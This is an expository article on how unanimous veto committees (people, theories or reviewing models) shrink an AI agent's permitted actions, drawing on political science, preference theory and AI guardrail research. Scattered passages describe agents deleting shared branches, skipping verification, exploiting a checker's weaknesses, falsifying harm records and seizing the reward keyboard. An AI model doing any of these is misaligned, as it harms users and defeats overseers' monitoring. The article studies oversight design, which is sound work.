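# How the range of permitted actions shrinks as more vetoes are added

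## Committees in which every member can block an action

A veto is the power to stop a decision by objecting to it. Presidents can veto legislation, and in some international bodies every government has a veto. Researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed a similar check on programs that act on their own. Before the program deletes a file, sends money or publishes a document, several parties can object, and any one objection stops the action. This makes the program more cautious, but the same parties will sometimes object to harmless and useful actions, so a program that enough parties can veto may be able to do almost nothing.

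The *committee* is the set of parties, called *members*, whose approval an agent needs for an action. Each member has its own utility function (a numerical score for how good it considers an outcome) or its own estimate of harm. A member has a *veto* if its objection alone blocks an action. The *permitted set* is the set of actions the committee's rule allows the agent to take. The *baseline* is what happens if none of the agent's proposals is approved, such as the agent doing nothing or asking a human.

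Under the strictest version of the rule, the agent departs from the baseline only when no member objects, and a member objects to any action they score below the baseline. An action *a* is therefore in the permitted set exactly when *u*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*b*) for every member *i*, where *u*ᵢ(*a*) is member *i*'s score for *a* and *b* is the baseline.

Economists say that one option *Pareto-dominates* another when it is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. The permitted set contains every action that Pareto-dominates the baseline, plus any action that leaves all members as well off as before. Gains to some members cannot offset a loss to another, so a member who would lose a minute can block an action that would save the others a month.

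### Six actions and three members

Suppose a programmer asks a software agent to tidy a shared project overnight and prepare it for release. In the baseline, the agent changes nothing until morning. Three people may hold vetoes: the programmer, a colleague who works on the same code, and the company's security officer. The numbers are each person's gain or loss compared with the baseline.

| Action | Programmer | Colleague | Security officer | In fact |
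|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix a failing test | +3 | +2 | +1 | useful |
| 2. Correct the documentation | +1 | +1 | 0 | useful |
| 3. Delete all old branches on the shared server | +2 | −8 | −3 | harmful |
| 4. Reformat every file | +4 | −1 | 0 | useful |
| 5. Release with the safety check switched off | +3 | +1 | −9 | harmful |
| 6. Install a faster testing library | +3 | +3 | −1 | useful |

The people and numbers are invented. The two harmful actions are modelled on examples in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent. In one, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and it started deleting the ones on the remote server. In the other, a release failed its preliminary check, and the agent tried again with a setting that skips verification. The last column of the table gives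 a judgement from outside the committee, which counts an action as harmful if anyone loses five points or more from it.

When the programmer is the only member, all six actions are permitted. Once the colleague joins, two are blocked. Deleting the branches would have destroyed the colleague's unfinished work, and the reformatting would have taken the colleague a few minutes to untangle, though it would have saved the programmer much more time. The security officer then blocks the unchecked release, but also the testing library, because somebody would have to vet it. The agent can now only fix the test and correct the documentation.

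The officer also objects to the deletion, but the colleague has already blocked it. If the officer had joined first, the officer's veto would have removed actions 3, 5 and 6, and the colleague's would have removed only the reformatting. The final permitted set is the same in either order, but the number of actions a veto removes depends on who is already on the committee.

When every member can block an action, adding a member can never enlarge the permitted set. Let *P* be the permitted set of the existing committee, and suppose a new member *m* joins. An action is now permitted only if *m* and all the old members accept it. Any action that all the old members accept was already in *P*, so the new permitted set is *P* minus whatever *m* objects to.

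Political scientists know this result from the study of constitutions. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a "veto player" as anyone who must agree before a policy can change, and called the set of policies that can defeat the status quo its "winset". The article's first proposition is that adding veto players does not enlarge the winset, for the reason just given.

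The proof assumes that the list of actions, the baseline and the existing members' judgements do not change. A new member who suggests a seventh action, or persuades the colleague to drop an objection, may well leave the agent with more permitted actions. The suggestion or the persuasion causes that increase, not the veto.

Adding a veto never enlarges the set of permitted actions, but its effect can range from nothing to total paralysis. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) describes a new veto player whose position lies among those of the existing ones as "absorbed", meaning that it changes nothing. For example, if a fourth member scores every action at the average of the first three members' scores, an action that none of the three loses by cannot lower that average, so the fourth never blocks anything the others would allow. A manager who wants the project frozen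 until Monday, however, would empty the permitted set at once. By Tsebelis's account, a French president from the parliamentary majority adds no effective veto, but one from outside it can. When François Mitterrand faced a majority of the right, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority had to reintroduce the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not stop.

### Preferences with gaps

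In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth arrived at the unanimous committee by studying single agents. Coherence theorems show, roughly, that an agent that never throws resources away must behave as if it were maximising one utility function. Many of these theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Wentworth considered an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

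This agent prefers pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. It will not trade pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. Its preferences have a gap between the two, which differs from indifference because an indifferent agent would swap freely in either direction.

Two members with vetoes, one who cares only about pepperoni and one who cares only about mushrooms, reproduce this behaviour exactly. Their scores are (0, 0) for plain cheese, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for both toppings. Switching from cheese to any other pizza lowers neither score, so both members allow it. The first member blocks a switch from pepperoni to mushroom, and the second blocks the reverse, because each would lose a point. No one can charge the committee for a series of trades that ends where it began, because it never accepts a trade that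 lowers either score.

Wentworth claims that a unanimous committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, provided they contain no cycles. The committee has two members for each pair of options that the agent refuses to trade in either direction. These two rank the pair in opposite ways and agree with every preference the agent has. Such rankings always exist, because one can extend a partial ordering to a complete one with either option of an unsettled pair ranked above the other. Together the two members block both swaps, and no member blocks a trade that the agent wants. Mathematicians call the smallest sufficient number of members the *order dimension* of the preferences. It is two in the pizza example, and for any number *n*, some preferences over 2*n* options need *n* members.

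Such an agent's final choice depends on where it starts and the order in which it receives offers. If it has plain cheese and is offered pepperoni first, it accepts and then turns down mushroom. If it is offered mushroom first, it keeps mushroom. Action 4 in the table works the same way. If the project is untouched, the colleague blocks the reformatting. If somebody had accidentally reformatted the files the day before, the programmer would block changing them back, because the programmer would lose four points. In both cases, the existing version stays. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) models the same effect in choice under uncertainty, where a chooser who cannot compare the options is biased towards the status quo.

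The permitted set thus depends as much on the baseline as on the membership. Suppose that leaving the project alone meant missing a deadline, lowering each member's score by two points, and that any of the six actions would meet the deadline, with the scores in the table unchanged. Actions 4 and 6 would then beat the baseline for all three members and return to the permitted set, while the two harmful actions would stay out. Tsebelis remarks that "default solution" is a more general term than "status quo" because the result of failing to agree may be worse than the present state of affairs. He declines to call stability good or bad in itself, since whether people want a system that is hard to change depends on whether they like the status quo.

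Wentworth's theorem is about behaviour, so an outside observer could describe an agent as a committee even if it has no separate parts that disagree. The gaps in its preferences may instead come from a lack of information or computing time. The committee's choices also depend more on the unanimity rule than on the subagents. If the mushroom member could remove the pepperoni whenever it failed to get its way, the same two members would produce quite different choices. Wentworth later doubted that such systems stay as they are, and *Why Not Subagents?* argues that they will tend to make contracts that fill the gaps in their preferences.

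The 2019 argument also left out uncertainty. In *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas study when preferences over gambles can be represented by a set of utility functions, so that *x* is at least as good as *y* exactly when every function in the set gives *x* at least as high an expected utility as *y*. This is the committee's rule, with expected utilities as the scores. Two conditions are necessary: strong independence, which requires that mixing both options with the same third option in the same proportion leaves the preference between them unchanged, and a continuity condition. McCarthy and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient when the space of options has countable dimension, but that in every space of uncountable dimension some preferences satisfy both and cannot be represented by a committee.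 These results don't establish whether an agent that nobody can exploit must have preferences that a committee can represent, which Wentworth left as a conjecture.

### What a member can be

McCarthy and colleagues note that the gaps may come from unsettled tastes, unsettled beliefs or both. The same calculation therefore covers very different kinds of members. It requires only a list of the actions each member accepts, and the permitted set is the actions that appear on every list.

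The familiar committees of this kind are made up of people. For years the governments of the European Community decided by unanimity in the Council of Ministers, so each government had a veto. The members can also be competing wants within one agent, as with Wentworth's subagents.

A committee member can also be a hypothesis about how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with a committee of "wise" humans whose theories all fit the available data. One of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. Suppose three theories put the chance of harm from an action at 0.1%, 0.2% and 5%, and the limit is 2%. The average is under 1.8%, so a vote with equal weights allows the action, even if the third theory is true and the chance of harm is really 5%. Blocking the action whenever the highest estimate is over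 the limit prevents this error, because the highest estimate can never be below the true theory's estimate. This rule gives every theory a veto, since a single estimate over the limit is enough to block the action. The paper then weights the theories by how plausible the data make them, so that a far-fetched theory counts less than a well-supported one.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that works in a similar way. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 95%. It then follows the policy whose worst result among those models is best, or sometimes lets a mentor choose. The models don't strictly have vetoes, because there is no minimum score a policy must reach. Adding models still resembles adding committee members,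 since raising the set level brings in more models, which can only make a given policy's worst case worse or leave it unchanged.

The fourth kind consists of language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. In Anthropic's system, a second model reviews the coding agent's riskier actions and can block them. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a procedure that uses a committee of several models. It draws a candidate answer from one of them at random and accepts it with a probability that depends on the lowest probabilities the models assign to it. At the strictest setting that still allows an answer, only the single lowest probability counts, so an answer that any one model would never give is always rejected. After a fixed number of rejected draws, the procedure returns no answer, which is called *abstention*.

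### Two kinds of error

A committee can make two kinds of error. A *false objection* is an objection to an acceptable action, and a *missed harm* is a harmful action that the committee allows.

Whether an action is "in fact acceptable" depends on a standard from outside the vote, and people can dispute that standard. When a hypothesis or a language model overestimates a danger, its objection is a mistake, but the colleague who objects to the reformatting really would lose a point. That objection is false only under the outside rule that a one-point loss is tolerable. Someone who thinks no member should ever lose anything would call the objection correct, and would see nothing in the table for a gentler rule to fix.

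*Harm prevented* is the share of harmful actions that the committee blocks, and *useful work lost* is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. In the table, the programmer alone blocks neither of the two harmful actions and none of the four acceptable ones. With the colleague added, the committee blocks one harmful action and one acceptable one. With all three members, it blocks both harmful actions and two of the acceptable ones. Since the permitted set can only shrink, a new veto never lowers either share. How fast the shares rise depends on how often members object and how much their objections overlap.

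Anthropic found that its reviewing model blocked 0.4% of the benign actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. The model let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. This second rate is rough because it represents only about nine actions.

A later experiment shows how much a second veto can add. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the requests they were asked to approve. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, and the model stopped 937, including all but six of those the testers stopped. A committee in which either could block a command would therefore have blocked 943 and missed 110. That is 800 more than the testers blocked alone, but only six more than the model blocked alone. The comparison covers only dangerous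 commands, so it doesn't show how much useful work the person's veto would have prevented.

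## How quickly the permitted actions run out

Suppose each member of a committee independently objects to 5% of the actions an agent proposes. The first member permits 95% of the actions. The second permits 95% of those, leaving 90% of the original actions, and the third leaves 86%. In general, *n* members who each object independently with probability *p* leave a fraction (1 − *p*)ⁿ of the actions.

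| Each member objects to | 10 members leave | 50 members leave | 100 members leave | Members needed to halve the permitted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 96% | 82% | 67% | 173 |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 5% | 60% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 7 |

Each member of the 5% committee would allow 19 actions out of 20, which isn't especially strict, but a hundred of them together block more than 99% of what the agent proposes. The top row uses the rate at which Anthropic's reviewing model blocked ordinary actions. At that rate, a committee can grow quite large before it blocks much of what the agent proposes.

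Each new veto removes fewer actions than the one before, even though it blocks the same share of what is left. If each member blocks 5% of the remaining actions, the first removes 5 out of every 100 on the original list and the fiftieth removes only 0.4.

If members object at different rates, the permitted share is the product of their acceptance rates. This product is at most *e* raised to minus the sum of the objection rates, because ln(1 − *p*) is never more than −*p*. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same bound for chains of reasoning in which one wrong step spoils the answer. For committees, the total of the objection rates therefore matters much more than how it is divided among members. A hundred members at 5% and five hundred at 1% both have a total of 5, and each group leaves between 0.5% and 0.7% of actions permitted.

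Adding steps to a task, like adding reviewers, raises the chance that something is wrongly blocked, so an error rate that seems negligible for one step may matter over a long task. If a single reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of steps and a night's work takes 100 steps, the agent finishes without a wrongly blocked step on 67% of nights. With five such reviewers, again independent, that falls to 13%.

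### When objections overlap

Real members' objections are seldom independent, so the share of actions permitted also depends on how much the objections overlap. The share is largest when all the objections fall on the same actions, because the committee then permits everything its strictest member accepts. It is smallest when no two members object to the same action. The objection rates then add up, leaving 1 − *np*, or nothing once *np* reaches one. Twenty members who each object to 5% of actions could therefore leave anything from 95% of actions to none, compared with 36% if their objections were independent.

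In the overnight software job, the colleague objects to two of the six actions and the security officer to three. Between one and three actions could remain permitted, depending on how much the objections overlap. If the objections were independent, we would expect 6 × 4/6 × 3/6 = 2 permitted actions. This happens to match the actual number, because the colleague and the officer overlap on one action, deleting the branches.

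Committees of specialists tend towards the end of the range where the most actions are blocked. If a lawyer, an accountant and a security officer each object only to problems in their own field, and few actions have problems in two fields, their objections hardly overlap and the committee blocks more actions than the independence formula predicts. Members with the same training or information tend to object to the same actions, so their committee blocks fewer.

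A simple model covers the ground between independence and full agreement. With probability *c*, all members share one verdict on an action, and with probability 1 − *c* they judge it independently. Each member still objects to a share *p* overall. The permitted share is then

*c*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At *p* = 5% and *c* = 0.5, a committee of 50 permits 51% of actions, compared with 7.7% for a committee of 50 independent members. A committee of 100 permits 48%. Adding more members cannot bring the figure below 47.5%, because on half of all actions they repeat the first member's decision.

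When committee members think alike, they leave the agent more freedom but give less protection against dangerous actions. Suppose five members each miss 17% of dangerous actions, the rate Anthropic measured for its reviewer. If they judge independently, all five miss the same danger about once in 7,000 cases. If they share a verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise, all five miss it in 8.5% of cases. That is only half the rate for one member, and a committee of a hundred would do no better.

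In this model, *c* is also the correlation between any two members' verdicts (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). Even with the same average objection rate, the correlation between pairs does not determine how much a large committee will permit. Suppose instead that members judge every action separately, but most actions draw almost no objections and a few draw a great many. If the actions' objection rates follow a beta distribution that gives the same average of 5% and the same correlation of 0.5 between members' verdicts, then 50 members permit about 80% of actions instead of 51%.

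When a text must meet several requirements at once, each requirement works like a veto. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) asked 15 language models to write texts under up to twelve requirements, such as avoiding the letter "e" or writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked each requirement with a fixed program. With eight requirements, the models met any given one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time.

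Multiplying 41% by itself eight times gives less than 0.1%, so the models did far better than the simplest version of the formula predicts. Yet Vasileva found that failures within a single model were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. The models beat the prediction partly because the 41% is an average over strong and weak models. If one model meets each requirement 80% of the time and another never meets any, their average is 40%. But the first meets all eight requirements 17% of the time, so the average success rate on all eight is 8.4%. The remaining correlation came mostly from shared causes. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences fails every requirement that depends on the sentence count.

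The models also met each individual requirement less often as more were added, from about 71% of the time with one requirement to 41% with eight. The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ holds *p* fixed, which is reasonable when the members judge a finished proposal. But when the agent tries to write one proposal that pleases everybody, *p* may rise with *n*, in which case the permitted actions will run out faster than the table shows.

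### Beating the baseline for everyone

So far the objection rate *p* has been an arbitrary number. Under the strictest rule, it depends on how the proposals compare with the baseline. If the baseline is a typical option, a random alternative will be better for a given member half the time, so *p* is 50%. If members' preferences are independent and there are no ties, the chance that the alternative is better for all *m* members is 2⁻ᵐ, which is one in 8 for three members, one in 1,024 for ten and about one in a million for twenty.

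*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) gives the chance that either of two random options dominates the other, which is twice the chance that a particular one dominates. Dominance is more common when the members' preferences are positively correlated and rarer when they conflict.

The chance that every member of a committee prefers a random alternative to the baseline depends heavily on how highly they rank the baseline. For a committee of ten, the chance is 35% if every member ranks the baseline below 90% of the alternatives, but one in ten billion if every member ranks it above 90% of them.

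These are the chances for a single alternative, but an agent usually has many. Allmendinger and colleagues simulated how often no other option dominates a given one. They used 30 random problems, each with ten yes-or-no choices and therefore 1,024 options. An option's score on each objective was the average of random amounts attached to its ten choices, and each objective can stand for one committee member. Fewer than 5% of options were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty. If the baseline is picked at random from these options, a committee of twenty will almost never have an alternative it can approve.

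With seven objectives, an average of 1,023/128, or about eight, other options dominate any given option, yet half of the options have none that dominate them. The average is this high because options that are bad for everyone have dozens of better alternatives, while fairly good options have none. An agent whose baseline is bad for every member can therefore have many permitted actions even under many vetoes, while an agent with a decent baseline may have no permitted alternative to it.

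Giving the agent a longer list of options helps little. In *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, Ilienko and Jin (2026) prove that among *n* random options with independent scores, it becomes unlikely that any option dominates another once the number of members rises well above 2 log₂ *n*. This threshold is about 20 members for a thousand options and 40 for a million, so twenty extra members offset a thousandfold increase in options. With half the threshold number of members, about one option on average dominates a randomly chosen baseline.

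### Whether any acceptable change exists

These results treat the options as separate items on a list. But an agent can often adjust a plan by degrees, and a committee that rejects every option on the list may still accept a small change to the current plan.

Suppose the plan for the overnight job has ten settings that the agent can adjust separately, such as the hours spent on testing or the share of files to reformat. A small change to the plan then has a direction in ten-dimensional space, given by how far each setting moves relative to the others. When changes are small, a member's gain or loss is nearly proportional to the size of the change, so a member that likes a change will dislike its reverse. Each member therefore accepts half of all directions. These lie on one side of a flat boundary through the baseline, in a region called a half-space. The committee can agree on a change only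 if some direction lies in every member's half-space.

Wendel (1962), in *A Problem in Geometric Probability*, worked out how likely that is. For *N* random half-spaces in *d* dimensions, the probability is

[C(*N*−1, 0) + C(*N*−1, 1) + … + C(*N*−1, *d*−1)] / 2ᴺ⁻¹,

where C(*a*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *a*. The formula holds if each member is equally likely to want a given change or its exact reverse, independently of which way the others lean, and if no *d* of the members' preferred directions happen to lie in a common flat surface through the baseline.

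With two settings, the proof is short. Each member's boundary is a line through the baseline, and *N* such lines cut the plane into 2*N* wedges. Each member accepts one side of their own line, so there are 2ᴺ possible combinations of accepted sides, all equally likely. For any wedge, exactly one of those combinations has every member accepting it. So 2*N* of the 2ᴺ combinations leave some action that every member accepts, which is 75% for three members, 50% for four and 2% for ten.

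In more dimensions, the argument is the same except for the number of regions. A new boundary splits each region it crosses in two. The old boundaries divide the new one, which has one dimension fewer, into pieces, and each piece lies in a different region that the new boundary crosses. If *R*(*N*, *d*) is the number of regions that *N* boundaries make in *d* dimensions, then *R*(*N*, *d*) = *R*(*N*−1, *d*) + *R*(*N*−1, *d*−1). Ludwig Schläfli solved this counting problem in the nineteenth century, and dividing his answer by 2ᴺ gives Wendel's formula.

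*Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967) uses the same regions to find how much room remains. The *R*(*N*, *d*) regions together fill the whole space, and any of them may be the acceptable one, so when an acceptable region exists, it takes up on average 1/*R*(*N*, *d*) of all directions. The two results for ten dimensions are as follows.

| Members | Chance that some change suits everyone | Average share of directions that suit everyone, when any do |
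|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 15 | 91% | 1 in 30,000 |
| 20 | 50% | 1 in 524,000 |
| 25 | 15% | 1 in 5.2 million |
| 30 | 3% | 1 in 33 million |
| 40 | 0.05% | 1 in 586 million |

With ten settings to adjust, a change that suits everyone always exists for up to ten members, because there are at least as many settings as members. After that the chance falls quickly. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) points out that Wendel's probability for *N* members and *d* settings equals the chance of getting at most *d* − 1 heads in *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The chance that an acceptable change exists is therefore one half at *N* = 2*d*. If members join one by one, the last acceptable direction disappears on average with member number 2*d* + 1, give or take √(2*d*). That is 21 plus or minus about 4 in ten dimensions, and 201 plus or minus 14 in a hundred.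 So in high dimensions, a modest percentage increase in members can take a committee from almost certainly having an acceptable change to almost certainly having none.

Cover and Efron also counted the sides of the acceptable region, each of which is one member's boundary. When a region survives, the average number of sides rises with the size of the committee but never exceeds 2(*d* − 1), or 18 in ten dimensions. Removing one member gives the agent more room only if that member's boundary is one of these sides. The other members are redundant and are the geometric version of Tsebelis's absorbed veto players.

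The number of dimensions is the number of independent ways a change can affect what the members care about. Two settings that always move together count as one, and a setting that no member cares about does not count. If the members judge every plan only by its cost, speed and risk, there are three dimensions however many settings the agent has, and the odds of finding an acceptable change fall to one half with six members. Adding a dimension that matters to the members, such as a way to compensate a team for its trouble, allows two more members at the same odds.

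The symmetry assumption is the weakest part of the argument when the theorem is applied to real committees, though it is milder than full independence. *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (Kabluchko and Tarasov, 2026) states the theorem for members whose preferences may depend on one another, provided that reversing any member's preferences leaves the overall probabilities unchanged. For instance, members may all care most about the same two settings, as long as a separate coin toss determines which way each member wants them to move. Most real committees fail even this condition, because nearly everyone prefers fewer bugs.

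Shared interests of this kind make the true odds better than Wendel's. When members are picked independently from one population with a continuous spread of preferences, the chance that an acceptable direction exists is at least Wendel's figure, according to a result by Wagner and Welzl cited in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021). The two are equal only when every possible change would split the population exactly in half. Leroux (2023), in *The minimum neighborliness of a random polytope*, proves the same bound whenever no flat surface contains a positive share of the population's preferences. Single-issue members break that condition. Two of them who want opposite things from the same setting immediately prevent the agent from changing it, though the agent may still be able to change other settings.

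A lopsided population delays deadlock but does not prevent it, unless there is some change that practically nobody would resist. Hayakawa and colleagues define α as the share of the population that would not gain from the least unpopular direction of change. They prove that the committee size at which deadlock becomes as likely as not is at most (3*d* + 1)/α. In ten dimensions with α = 5%, this limit is 620 members, while Wagner and Welzl's bound gives a minimum of 20.

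Wendel's formula assumes that committee members are picked independently. If two opposing sides each appoint a member for every issue, the committee can deadlock with far fewer members than the formula predicts. The pairs of subagents in Wentworth's construction, which rank two options in opposite ways, are an extreme case. The geometric argument also assumes that every member could gain from some small change. A member who already has its ideal plan would lose from any change, so its veto alone empties the permitted set.

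### Searching for an approved action

A committee may have some proposal it would approve even if it would reject almost every random one. With twenty members in ten dimensions, a random direction suits everyone about once in a million tries, but half the time a suitable direction exists. The agent's options then depend on how well it searches.

The simplest search is to keep proposing candidates until one passes. If each candidate passes with probability *q*, independently of the others, the agent needs 1/*q* candidates on average. For a committee of 100 independent members who each veto 5% of candidates, *q* is 0.59% and the average is about 169 candidates. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses the rule that *K* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ᴷ. By that rule, the agent has a 37% chance of having no approval after 169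 candidates. To be 95% sure of an approval, it has to be ready to make about 505 proposals.

If every member reviews every candidate, one approval takes about 16,900 reviews. If the members review in turn and stop at the first objection, it takes about 3,360. Either way, the number of candidates needed per approval doubles with roughly every fourteen extra members, reaching about 28,500 with 200 members. If the members are people, reviewing the candidates becomes unfeasible long before the group is that large.

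Repeated tries also tend to fail for the same reason, which makes the search longer than the formula predicts. Vasileva let three models try each task five times and counted a success if any attempt met all the requirements. If the attempts had been independent, success rates should have risen by up to 51 to 54 percentage points, but the largest gains were 22 to 24 points. If a member objects to the task itself, no rewording of the proposal will help.

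An agent that knows what the members want can find an acceptable action much more easily than one that guesses. In the geometric model, finding a direction that every member accepts is a linear programming problem. With ten settings and twenty members, only one direction in half a million is acceptable, but a computer can find one almost instantly. Much of the apparent difficulty of satisfying a large committee therefore comes from making proposals without knowing what its members want.

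A more serious drawback of searching is that it also finds harmful actions that the committee wrongly approves. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is harmful, and the 100-member committee passes 0.59% of acceptable candidates and 0.1% of harmful ones. An agent that makes one proposal and abstains if the committee blocks it will do harm once in 100,000 tasks. An agent that keeps proposing until something passes will do harm about once in 590 tasks. Searching multiplies both useful work and harm by about 170.

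The committee still reduces the persistent agent's rate of harm sixfold, from the one in a hundred tasks expected with no committee. This reduction comes entirely from the committee passing acceptable candidates about six times as often as harmful ones. Strictness alone protects only against agents that give up. If the members objected at random, passing acceptable and harmful candidates at the same rate, a persistent agent would be no safer with a hundred members than with none.

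Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect in programming. They had language models write solutions to coding problems until one passed a basic set of tests, then used a much larger set to check which passing solutions were correct. The share of wrong solutions among those that passed rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems in the first few tries, and a pass on the remaining hard ones was more likely to be a fluke.

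They then gave a correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, the best policy for all four models shown was to stop after at most five attempts, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the best policy was to make no attempts. Their tests never rejected a correct program, so their setting is easier than a committee with many false objections, where even an easy task may need a long search. The cap on rejected draws in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* also limits how long the search can run.

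These calculations also assume that the agent picks candidates without regard to the committee's weaknesses. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on an imperfect checker's feedback may learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of solving the task. An agent that learns this from the committee's past verdicts will propose more and more of the harmful actions that members tend to miss, so its rate of harm can rise well above the one in 590 expected from blind search.

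## Keeping every veto and passing blocked decisions to a human

A committee that blocks nearly every action may still be worth keeping if a human can handle the blocked decisions. Under this approach, every member keeps its veto. The agent carries out the actions that all members accept and refers the rest to a human, who decides what to do instead.

### Obeying the highest estimate of harm

The case for full vetoes is clearest when the members are theories about the world, one of them is correct, and nobody knows which. In Bengio and colleagues' example of the "wise" humans, the committee's highest risk estimate is always at least as high as the correct member's, so if the highest estimate is within the limit, the true risk is too.

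Adding members doesn't weaken this guarantee. *CIVeX* (2026) shows the same for statistical estimates. It describes a program that checks an AI agent's actions on computer systems, such as restarting a service or moving a database, against several candidate diagrams of what causes what. For each diagram, the program estimates the action's benefit cautiously enough that, if the diagram is correct, the estimate is too high at most, say, 5% of the time. It allows the action only if none of the estimates is negative. A harmful action can pass only when the correct diagram's estimate is too high, so the chance that an action is harmful and passes is at most 5%, however many diagrams there are. If one favourable diagram were enough to allow an action, the program would have to divide the 5% among all the diagrams to keep the same guarantee.

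The 5% is a share of all proposed actions, including those that the program blocks. If a strict committee approves only 4% of proposals, the guarantee would hold even if every approved action were harmful. The guarantee therefore offers little protection against an agent that keeps making proposals until one passes.

### Which theories get a veto

The guarantee also requires the correct theory to be on the committee. Giving every conceivable theory a veto would ensure this, but some far-fetched theory predicts disaster from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues therefore give each theory a weight, which starts as its prior probability. After each observation, they multiply the weight by the probability that the theory gave to that observation, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one. They then list the theories from heaviest to lightest. The *n*th theory on the list gets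 a veto if

*w*ₙ ≥ α(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ),

where *w*ₙ is its weight and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only the heaviest theory qualifies, and lowering α admits more of them.

A run of misleading observations could make the correct theory lose its place, but this is unlikely. One divided by the correct theory's weight never rises on average, like the price of a share with no expected gain. If such a price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value, an investor could profit on average by buying the share and selling it at that moment, which is impossible. So the correct theory's weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior value. By the same reasoning, for any probability δ, the weight has at least a 1 − δ chance of never falling below δ times its prior value.

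Proposition 4.5 of the paper follows from this. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the correct theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the committee's highest estimate, at any time or for any action. This is because the correct theory's weight stays above α and the weights on the list never add up to more than one, so the correct theory always passes the test for a veto.

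This condition requires a very large committee. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely theories and we accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. Then α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At that setting, all 1,024 theories start with a veto, and a theory loses it only after observations have cut its weight at least twentyfold. At α = 0.1, only ten of the 1,024 tied theories start with a veto. The choice is arbitrary, and the correct theory has about a 1% chance of being included.

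A large committee can also protect against tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when somebody records harm. The two make identical predictions while the records are accurate, so no amount of data favours the first over the second. An agent that trusted only the second would see nothing wrong with falsifying the records. If α is small enough, both theories keep their vetoes, and the first theory blocks even the first attempt at falsification, provided it counts falsification as harmful. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about an agent that might seize the keyboard its operators use to enter its rewards, but they call the argument informal and say the matter isn't settled.

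### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever had some of ten possible features, chosen at random and visible to the agent. A lever's average payoff was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list, which the agent had to infer from its winnings. Each pull added random noise with a standard deviation of one. Each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists served as a theory, and all were equally likely at first.

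The machine exploded, ending the episode, if a single payoff exceeded a limit. The limit was roughly the average payoff one would expect the best lever to have, and a lever whose average equalled the limit would set off an explosion on half of its pulls. The most profitable levers were therefore also the most dangerous, which the paper compares to a business whose profits conflict with safety. An episode lasted at most 25 pulls, and the agent favoured levers with higher expected payoffs.

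Four guardrails each blocked any lever whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a threshold *C*. If a guardrail blocked all ten levers, the episode ended.

| Guardrail | Estimate compared with *C* | Result over 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | The highest estimate among theories with a veto | Depended strongly on α |
| One cautious theory | The estimate of the theory with the highest product of weight and estimated harm | About as restrictive as a committee with a small α |
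| Average | The weighted average of all the theories' estimates | No deaths at small *C*, frequent deaths at larger *C* |
| Cheating | The correct theory's estimate | Almost no deaths at small enough *C*, many at *C* = 10% |

With a small α, the committee was large and blocked almost every lever, even at lenient thresholds, because the highest of many estimates tends to be well above the truth. There were therefore few explosions and little reward. With α close to one, the committee seldom blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Reward rose with the extra risk up to a point, but at *C* = 10% and high α, early explosions began to reduce it. Middling values of α gave results close to those of the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse on both reward and explosions.

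Even the cheating guardrail, whose estimates were perfect, was unsafe at *C* = 10%. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times in a row has a 93% chance of an explosion. Choosing how much risk to tolerate per action is separate from choosing who has a veto.

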